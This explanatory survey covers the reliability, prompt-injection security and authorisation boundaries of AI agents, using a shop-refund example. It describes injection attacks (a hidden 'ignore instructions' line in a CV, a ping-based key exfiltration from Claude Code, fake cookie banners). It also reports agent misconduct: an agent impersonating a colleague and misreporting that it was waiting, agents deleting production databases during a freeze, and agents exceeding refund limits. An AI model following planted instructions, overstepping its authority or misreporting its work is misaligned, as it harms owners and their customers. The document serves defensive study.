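# Reliability, security and boundaries of autonomous AI agents in operation

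## Basic ideas about agents, reliability and boundaries

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools to pursue a goal. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. With tools, it can query a database, run a program, send an email or pay out money, often with nobody watching each step. Its mistakes can then change accounts, files and other people's property, rather than just producing a wrong sentence that a reader can ignore.

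The harness is ordinary software between the model and the tools. It supplies the model with text, executes the actions the model requests and applies permissions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and the harness together.

### The agent loop

For example, the owner of a small online shop might use an agent to handle her inbox. The agent can read emails, look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. She has told it to refund damaged goods but to leave any refund above £50 to her. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked.

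1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will read: the owner's instructions, a description of each tool, and the email.
2. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, a request for one action. Here it asks for the details of order 4417.
3. The harness checks that the request is valid and permitted, then queries the shop's database.
4. The harness adds the result to the context (one kettle, £38, delivered on Tuesday), and the model reads everything again.

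On the second pass, the model requests a refund of £38, and the payment company confirms it. On the third, it replies to the customer. On the fourth, it produces a closing message with no tool call, and the harness ends the run. The log of all these messages, calls and results is the execution record.

Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, writes the loop as two formulas. The action at step t is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the current state, aₜ ~ π(a | sₜ). The state holds the goal, the context and anything retrieved from memory. The next state depends on the old one, the action and its observed result, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). Since actions are drawn at random, the same email can lead to a refund today and a request for a photograph tomorrow. Each result also goes back into the state, so an early misreading can stay there for every later step.

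### Three questions about the shop

The owner will first want to know whether the agent is reliable, meaning that it does its job every time. Suppose the agent refunds a customer £38 for a kettle, but the payment company's confirmation gets lost. The agent tries again, and the customer receives £76. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials.

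Security concerns whether an outsider can redirect the agent. For example, a stranger who has never bought anything could send an enquiry with a line telling the agent that the owner has approved a £45 refund to the stranger's account, and an insecure agent would pay it.

An agent can overstep its boundaries, doing more than its owner authorised, without being attacked or making an error. Suppose a customer is furious that her £180 coffee machine arrived broken, and the agent immediately refunds the full price. Her claim is valid and the refund satisfies her, but the owner had reserved decisions on refunds of that size for herself.

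A single success rate does not show these differences. Wang, Wen and colleagues define a task by a goal, a set of conditions that must keep holding, a set of authorised actions and a budget. A run completes the task if the goal holds at the end. It complies with policy only if every action is also in the authorised set. The coffee machine refund therefore counts as completion without compliance. An agent that stops and passes the case to the owner does not complete the task but still ends safely. Security adds the condition that planted text gains no authority over the agent's actions.

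In real runs, these failures occur together. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent, and a pass-or-fail score would not record either of them.

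What an agent is authorised to do is often less clear than a £50 limit. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents and counted a case as a boundary violation if the agent reached or acted beyond what users understood they had delegated. Under this definition, the users' understanding sets the limit, even where they never wrote it down.

### Stated and enforced boundaries

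The shop's £50 limit is a stated boundary, which means it is a sentence in the context and holds only if the model follows it. An enforced boundary is a limit that software outside the model imposes. For example, the payment tool could reject every request above £50, or the agent's account with the payment company could lack permission to make larger payments.

Enforcement is stronger than instructions because of how the loop works. The model only produces text, and nothing happens until the harness executes a request, so a check at that point works whatever the model has produced. Instructions to the model can fail, as in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during a declared freeze on changes.

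But enforcement also has gaps. A cap of £50 per refund allows four refunds of £45 for one coffee machine, while the same cap per order would not. Some instructions can't be enforced at all. A permission setting can limit the amount of a refund, but it can't verify a customer's claim that a kettle is cracked, so the owner can only instruct the agent on how to judge the claim.

### Prompt injection

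The stranger's email is a case of prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview.

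The essay's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command's structure before the user's text arrives, so that the database can treat the text only as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works because SQL, the database language, has a grammar that lets a program tell commands from values. English has no such grammar. "Refund this customer" reads the same in the owner's instructions and in a stranger's email, and the model receives both in one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes.

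Harnesses label the text a model reads with markers that show which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a way to measure how much these labels help. The test takes short probe instructions that a model follows when they appear among its instructions, moves them into the part of the prompt marked as data, and counts how many the model then ignores. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on a text's style than on its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary.

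*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that better training can never make a model separate trusted from untrusted text completely. If both sources are equally common, a judge who sees only the model's internal representation of a text and must guess its source has a minimum error rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations, to 1, when the two distributions never overlap, so the error vanishes only when there is no overlap. Single tokens clearly overlap, since both kinds of text use the same words. For representations deeper in the model, which also reflect the surrounding text, the paper assumes the overlap rather than deriving it, which leaves the argument open to challenge. The argument also gives no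 estimate of how often real attacks succeed, and it does not cover systems in which software outside the model decides on tool calls.

A small experiment suggests that models are more vulnerable to injected instructions when they receive system instructions and user input in a single stream. In *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), two small models trained to take in the two as separate streams followed injected instructions less often, on nearly every benchmark, than the same models trained on one stream.

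David C advises designers to assume that the model is "inherently confusable" and to constrain its actions with safeguards outside it. The essay also cites a rule of thumb that an agent should have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. This rule is hard to follow in the shop example because the agent's whole job is to issue refunds based on emails from strangers, who are not allowed to issue refunds themselves.

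### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent needs three tool calls to refund one kettle. Suppose a supplier recalls a batch of kettles, and the agent needs twenty steps to find the affected orders, check which customers have already returned theirs, calculate and pay the refunds, write to everyone affected, and correct the stock list. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all twenty succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance that every step succeeds drops below one half at 69 steps.

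Dependence between steps can make the true figure higher or lower than this product. Alenezi's claim that the product is an upper bound in practice, because errors can cascade, is therefore too strong.

Cascading errors make an agent less reliable over a long run. A 95% success rate for a step may come from testing it from a clean start, whereas step twelve of a real run starts from whatever the first eleven left behind. If step three produces a list of orders that looks right but omits a day, the later steps work from incomplete data. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs and found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step. Some of that ratio probably reflects difficulty, since a hard task produces strings of errors whether or not one causes the next.

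Recovery has the opposite effect, because an agent that notices the missing day can go back for it. In the same runs, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of cases after a first mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues show how much recovery matters with a toy model, whose probabilities are illustrative rather than measured. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. After 100 steps, about one run in ten has avoided permanent failure. If the agent also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about six in ten avoid it.

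Positive correlation between steps also raises the figure. The agent might get every step right in 95 recalls out of 100 and every step wrong in the other five because it cannot read the supplier's file format. Its success rate per step would still be 95%, and so would its chance of getting all twenty steps right.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the textbook calculation directly. It set models chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks, and also set the subtasks singly. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks which, multiplied over 20 subtasks, predicts a success rate of about 35%, but it completed 72.7% of the chains of that length. The paper offers correlated competence as one explanation and its grading as another, since the grading checks the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on, but not every intermediate step. The chains of 20 may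 also have contained fewer than 20 steps, because successful runs needed a median of only 14 tool calls on the chains left after excluding those that no model passed. The result therefore refutes the upper bound for these tasks, but the size of the gap is partly due to the set-up.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which draws on 10,664 runs, reports results closer to the simple picture. A geometric decline in success with task length fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Both findings can hold, because the success rate can fall by a constant proportion per step and still fall more slowly than single-step tests would predict.

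A related debate is whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. The evidence is a curve from the research organisation METR that plots agents' success rates against the time a human needs for the same task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that the risk per minute of human time is constant, which would give each agent a half-life. An agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. In 2026 Ord withdrew the idea and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve cannot settle the question. Agents tend to fail early on hard tasks, so the later part of the curve mostly reflects easy ones, and the risk can appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. Repeated runs of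 the same task can help distinguish these possibilities. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs tentatively suggests a rising risk for five frontier models, but it relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify. In METR's newer release, the answer depends on how the human times were obtained.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent step errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That description also seems right for the 36% figure. The owner can conclude from it that 95% reliability per step does not assure success over a long task, but she can learn little from it about how her own agent will perform.

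### Autonomy as a setting

How much harm a failure does to the owner depends partly on how often she checks on the agent. Autonomy is how much an agent does between two points at which a person takes part. The owner chooses this at deployment, whichever model she uses. She can approve each action before the harness executes it, or she can read a report in the evening. Only the first arrangement lets her stop the duplicate refund before the money is sent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues similarly note of their incidents that one model on one task can fail differently under different configurations.

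*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. If a shop owner has an agent for her email, then as operator she answers the mail herself and asks the agent for drafts. As collaborator she divides the inbox with it, and as consultant she lets it lead and answers its questions. As approver she hears from it only in specified risky cases, such as a refund above £50, and as observer she can only monitor it. The paper treats autonomy as separate from both an agent's capability and its range of tools, so an agent that can use only a calculator may still run all day without supervision.

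Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses Feng's five levels to sort companies' agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and to the levels of driving automation. The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, and level 3 means collaboration between equals on one of them, while on Feng's scale the agent already leads at that level.

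Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to measure autonomy from an agent's source code instead of observing it run. Three raters scored ten applications on the actions available, the environment, how the agents interact, the human's role and how visible the agents' activity is. Their agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but only 0.30 on which actions an application could take. This low agreement is a problem because the possible actions largely determine the possible damage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified autonomy only as low or high, because incident reports rarely record enough detail for finer distinctions.

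### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on reliability, security and boundaries comes from very different kinds of sources. Design arguments use a system's structure to establish what an agent inside it cannot do, however the model behaves. Benchmarks measure how often agents succeed at fixed tasks, sometimes over many attempts at the same task. In attack tests, researchers plant hostile text or a tempting shortcut and record what the agent does. Execution records let a reader trace a failed run back to the step where it went wrong. Usage data from agent suppliers show how much autonomy people give agents and how often they step in. In studies of supervision, people oversee an agent's work and researchers record which errors they catch. In field trials, agents run for days or weeks on real or realistic duties. Incident reports reconstruct a particular failure, either in a production system or in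 a laboratory test that reached systems outside the lab. Incident collections and surveys cover many cases or many people's answers, in less detail.

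## Limits enforced by design

An enforced boundary, such as a £50 cap per order at the payment company, holds whatever text the model produces. The owner can show this from how the software around the model works, without predicting how the model will behave, and the argument still holds if she replaces the model.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Every action on a protected resource must pass through a reference monitor, software that compares each request with a written policy and permits or rejects it. A limit enforced this way holds if the policy describes the right actions, the monitor works correctly even when the model attacks it, and nothing can bypass the monitor. According to *Ring-0 by Default*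 (2026), most agents took on the functions of an operating system within three years, but their designs treat the model as a cooperative component.

Designers can easily overlook a route around the monitor. The position paper describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, whose harness required a person's approval for many commands that could send data out but let "ping" run without it. Ping looks up a domain name, then checks whether the computer at that address responds. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and ping a domain name that contained them, so the lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server.

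### Layers around the agent

A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The shop's sandbox could hold the returns policy and some product photos, with network access only to the order database, the mail server and the payment company. The agent then can't read the owner's tax returns, because they aren't in the sandbox, and it can't upload anything to an unknown website. It can still email the whole customer list to a stranger, because it needs the mail server for ordinary replies. The sandbox is also software with faults, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 escaped theirs through shared infrastructure.

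Credentials, the keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of access, determine what the agent can do in each service it can reach. If the owner gives the agent her own login to the payment company, it can issue refunds but also change the shop's bank details. Under least privilege, it gets a credential that only allows refunds on existing orders, with a cap per order. If that credential also expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

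Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. The position paper explains that the developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task changes with the conversation. The shop's refund duty is stable enough for a fixed list, but if the agent is told to "sort out the kettle recall", nobody knows at the start which systems it will need.

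The owner can test new instructions on a copy of the shop, with invented orders, the payment company's test mode and a mail server that delivers nothing. If the agent deletes the order database there, she loses only the copy. This works as long as the test agent has no live credentials and no network route to the live systems. Telling the agent it is in a test environment does not prevent it from reaching them.

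Backups help when other limits fail to stop a harmful action. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed agent architecture, saves the state of a file or database before each destructive action so that a person can restore it. The agent's credentials must not give access to these copies. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent deleted both the production database and the backups of PocketOS, a software company.

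Restoring a backup can also erase valid changes made since. Suppose the agent wrongly marks every kettle as sold out on Monday, and the owner notices on Wednesday. If she restores the database from just before the error, she corrects the stock list but loses two days of orders. *EvoUndo* (2026) used 300 tasks that required undoing one change while keeping a later, valid one. Restoring a full snapshot failed on all 300. Restoring only the values that the bad change had affected worked much better.

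Restoring a snapshot cannot reverse a payment or unsend an email, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms that reverse outside effects were rarer still.

A harness that requires approval for irreversible actions needs a way to identify them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility and applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs. A guard based on these classes stopped the relevant action for approval in all 29 runs with an attributable attack, while a rule that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The classes are uncertain, however. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved ratings for 148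 tools, and only 75 of those ratings matched the registry.

Finally, the monitor can refuse by default. It permits a request only if an explicit rule covers it, so if the owner never wrote a rule about gift vouchers, a voucher refund waits for her decision. A list of forbidden actions permits everything else, so it fails as soon as someone finds a harmful action that isn't on it. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework with no test results yet, proposes that systems hold, narrow or escalate an action when authority is missing or policy is unclear. In one of its examples, an agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but software does not send it until the required approval exists. Software can recognise that no rule covers a request, but not that the owner would object to a request that a rule does cover.

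### Designs against prompt injection

The layers above limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but the agent can still misuse anything it needs for its job. Other designs try to stop hostile text from triggering consequential actions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest design limit. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The limit is two because the worst attacks need all three. For example, a spam email can make an agent forward its owner's inbox only if the agent processes the email, has access to the inbox and can send messages.

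The shop agent has all three properties because it reads emails from strangers, looks up customers' orders and sends out money. The owner could remove the first by accepting emails only from people she trusts, but then most customers couldn't complain. If she removed the second, the agent couldn't check claims against orders. She therefore restricts the third by having the agent draft each refund for her to confirm. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm blindly, and that the rule doesn't address excessive privileges or agents' mistakes. For example, an agent can delete the wrong table without having read any hostile input.

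*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns for letting an agent read untrusted text and still act. They follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. In the shop, the patterns would work as follows.

| Pattern | Use in the shop | What hostile text can still do |
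|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "send the returns form", and never sees the result | Trigger the wrong item on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any email | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only "damaged" or "not damaged" | Get its own email misclassified |
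| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles placeholders, while a model without tools reads the text behind them | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program, which then runs on the emails | Change values that the program uses |
| Context-minimisation | The harness deletes the customer's message before the model writes a reply | Influence the lookup made before the deletion |

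The patterns differ in how much they let the agent do. An action-selector can do little harm, but it can't work out a refund. A program can work one out, but it leaves more for an attacker to influence.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts, and the shop example shows how they fit together.

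The owner asks the agent to refund every damaged item that cost £50 or less. A planning model reads her request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails, and writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

```
for email in unread_emails():
    claim = reader("Which order? Is it damaged?", email)
    order = find_order(claim.order_number)
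    if claim.damaged and order.price <= 50:
        refund(order.card, order.price)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. At the second line it passes the email to the reader, a second model that has no tools. For the cracked kettle, the reader fills in "4417" and "yes". The interpreter stores both values, and the planning model never sees them.

Every value carries two kinds of label. "Sources" records where it came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. The number 4417 came from a customer's email. The card details came from the order database, and only the owner and that customer may see them. The interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others.

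Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels. The function returns either permission or a refusal with a reason. The shop's policy for refunds could require the card details and the price to come from the order database.

Now the stranger writes that the owner has approved a £45 refund to his account. Even if the reader treats the claim as true, it can only fill in an order number and a yes or no. The program has no step that pays an account named in an email, and nothing the stranger writes can add one. Since he gives no valid order number, the lookup finds nothing and he gets no money.

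The labels matter when the program does contain such a step. Suppose the owner had asked the agent to refund customers to whichever account they name. The stranger could then quote a real order and supply his own account number as an argument to a legitimate call. Separating the two models would not prevent this, but the label shows that the account number came from an email, so the policy blocks the call. Similarly, if the stranger asks for the details of someone else's order, the "Readers" label lets a policy block the reply.

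The program used a number from an email to find order 4417, so the whole order record depends on untrusted text. A policy that forbade all such dependence would also block the honest customer's refund. The owner therefore has to write a policy that allows an email to determine the order but not the account.

### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, using five models. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The agents ran without any security policies, so the loss came from CaMeL's separation of planning from reading. Adding policies could only have blocked more tasks. Each task involved several agents, so the results may be a poor guide to how CaMeL affects one agent working alone.

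Nikolaou and colleagues did test CaMeL with policies switched on. With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacker present, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The policies blocked at least 17 of the others. A shop owner would see those blocks as false alarms. *AgentSys* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, reports the least favourable test. CaMeL let no attack through but completed only 29.97% of the harmless tasks, and it used 6.09 million tokens compared with the rival's 3.25 million. Because that comparison is with another defence, it doesn't show how many more tokens CaMeL uses than an unprotected agent.

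Part of the spread probably comes from how well the tools' output formats were described. The planning model has to write code that processes a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions to get reasonable results.

Good descriptions don't remove CaMeL's main weakness, which is that the agent plans before it has the facts. If the supplier replies that kettles from one warehouse are safe, an ordinary agent can then check which warehouse each order came from, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most failed tasks to committing to a plan early in this way. In some runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the calling agent's program continued with that data.

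### Successors in 2026

Some of CaMeL's successors try to make advance planning more flexible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes branches for situations it can't see yet, such as a login page or a cookie banner, and a separate model reports which one has come up. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

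Attackers could also exploit the branches. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan said to deal with cookie banners. The attack only steered the agent down an existing branch, without adding any instruction. Policies help little here because an action such as "click at this point" can't be interpreted without the image on the screen.

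Labels can also cause problems. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines label creep, the spread of sensitive labels as agents work. If the shop agent remembers one customer's address, everything it writes afterwards may count as private, and a strict policy then blocks even a routine message to the supplier. The researchers simulated thousands of random tasks without a language model and counted the share of tool calls that ended up with a sensitive label. Letting agents communicate directly and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced this share. But even an ideal layout could not prevent the spread, so such systems also need safe ways to remove labels. The count overstates the practical loss wherever a policy would allow some of the labelled calls.

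*APPA* (2026) gives a blocked agent approved ways to continue. It completed 64.2% to 91% of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, though the result holds only for the policies and attacks tested.

Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details from a database and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the details elsewhere. The coordinator's planning model never received this instruction, but its program pasted the summary into the request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the request as its user's instructions and sent the extra email, although both agents had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every hierarchy of such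 agents that can pass tool results along in requests. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, carries trusted instructions and untrusted values in separate channels, which lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before anything runs. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every refund must eventually appear in the accounts". CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite set of states and tests whether every possible path obeys the rule. It caught all seven unsafe plans in a security-monitoring scenario, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The seven rules were chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows a difference in scope but is little evidence of how often such plans occur. Checks made in advance also can't use facts that exist only at run time, and CaMeLoT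 could reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) replaces the informal argument for labels with a theorem that changing the untrusted data can't change any value the system treats as trusted. CaMeL's current software doesn't meet this guarantee. Suppose a program starts with "needs review: no" and changes it to "yes" if an email looks suspicious. If an attacker writes an innocent-looking email, the value stays at "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email's content determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this gap.

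### What the guarantees leave open

All these guarantees are relative to a policy, and the policy can be wrong. If the policy caps each refund but the owner meant to cap total refunds per order, the monitor will still enforce the policy as written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats verifying that a policy captures what the user meant as an open research problem.

A refund can also comply with a sound policy and still be wrong. Suppose a customer falsely claims that her kettle is cracked, and the program refunds her £38. The order exists, the amount is under the limit and the money goes to the card that paid for the kettle. CaMeL guarantees only that her email can't make the agent act outside the program and the policy.

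Untrusted text may also contain an honest mistake. If the customer types 4471 instead of 4417, the program may refund the wrong order. The reader model could also swap the digits when the email is correct. In both cases the label correctly shows that the number came from an email, but neither the label nor the theorem guarantees that the number is right. Better security therefore doesn't establish reliability, and the owner still has to measure how often the agent gets ordinary cases right.

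### Whether strict limits leave agents useful

People use agents because agents can decide what to do next based on what they have just read. The patterns restrict this ability, so critics can fairly say that the patterns secure an agent by turning it back into a conventional program. The drop in task success in the tests above supports this criticism, as do false alarms on tasks that nobody had attacked.

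Beurer-Kellner and colleagues defend the restriction. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, so they ask which useful agents people can build within limits. They work through ten applications, including a customer service chatbot and an assistant for email and calendars. The loss from such limits may also shrink as models improve. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, stronger models generally lost less, though the losses did not strictly follow model strength.

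This reply is convincing for work like the shop's refunds, where the steps hardly vary and a wrong payment is expensive. It is weaker for tracing an unfamiliar software fault, where each finding determines the next step. For that kind of work, an owner will mostly have to rely on the sandbox, narrow credentials and protected backups, which limit what the agent can destroy but leave it free to choose its steps.

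### Agent identity and the NIST project

A monitor can only apply the right rules if it can identify who is making a request and for whom. If the agent uses its owner's login, the payment company can't tell the owner's refunds from the agent's or set different limits for them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, published this draft concept paper in February 2026.

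One of these standards, OAuth, lets a service issue tokens for limited access, so the owner never has to share her password. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, already relies on it. Other standards cover issuing cryptographic identities to running programs, or creating and revoking accounts across many systems. The project would also link each agent to the person who delegated the task and record the agent's actions under its own identity.

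The paper mostly asks questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove its authority for a given action, and whether its identity should last only as long as a task. It also asks how to limit the effects of a prompt injection that has already succeeded. The first phase covers agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, such as a customer's agent writing to the shop. Booth and colleagues plan a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

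Comments closed on 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. It is an announcement, dated 10 November 2026, of a conference talk on the feedback and NIST's next steps. David Soto, Trellix's security chief, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting".

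## Benchmarks that repeat the same task

A refund cap limits what a mistake can cost the shop owner, but she also needs to know how often her agent will make one. Researchers usually estimate this with a benchmark, typically by running every task once and reporting the share that the agent solved. A single run doesn't show how consistently the agent solves the same task, which matters to the owner because her agent will get the same kinds of request over and over.

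### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents handle 100 kinds of request. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every kind, and each attempt is independent of the others. Agent B always solves the same 90 kinds and never solves the other ten. Both have an average success rate of 90%.

Now suppose eight customers send the same kind of request. Agent A handles all eight correctly with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Agent B handles all eight correctly for 90% of the kinds of request, and none for the rest. Once the owner has found the ten kinds agent B fails on, she can handle those herself and leave the others to it. Agent A can fail on any kind, so she would have to check everything.

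Pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, separates the two agents. If attempts are independent and pₜ is the success rate on task t, pass^k is the average of pₜᵏ over all tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test eight drafts of a program and keep one that works, but a shop can't pay eight refunds and keep only the correct one. Pass@8 would also rank agent A (almost 100%) above agent B (90%).

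Agents A and B are the two extremes. Any agent that averages 90% with independent attempts has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%, and the average alone doesn't show where in that range.

Researchers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds at a task in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. A direct estimate of pass^8 requires at least eight runs.

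### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured repeated success along with several other properties. The researchers, all at Princeton, looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability and found four recurring dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
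- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when the wording, the data format or the tools change.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is right.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

They split these into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. This describes the version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The first preprint covered 14 models and had a mistake in one of its formulas.

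The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks are questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The agent succeeds if its short answer matches the stored one. In the 26 τ-bench airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings under a written policy. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

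According to the paper, every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task that imitated how people type, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. In separate runs, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with probability 0.2, or changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the execution records for broken rules.

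### Results on each dimension

The study's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows the current results. The τ-bench values in the table below come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Verified τ-bench tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
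| Average success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Share without a rule violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability, without safety | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

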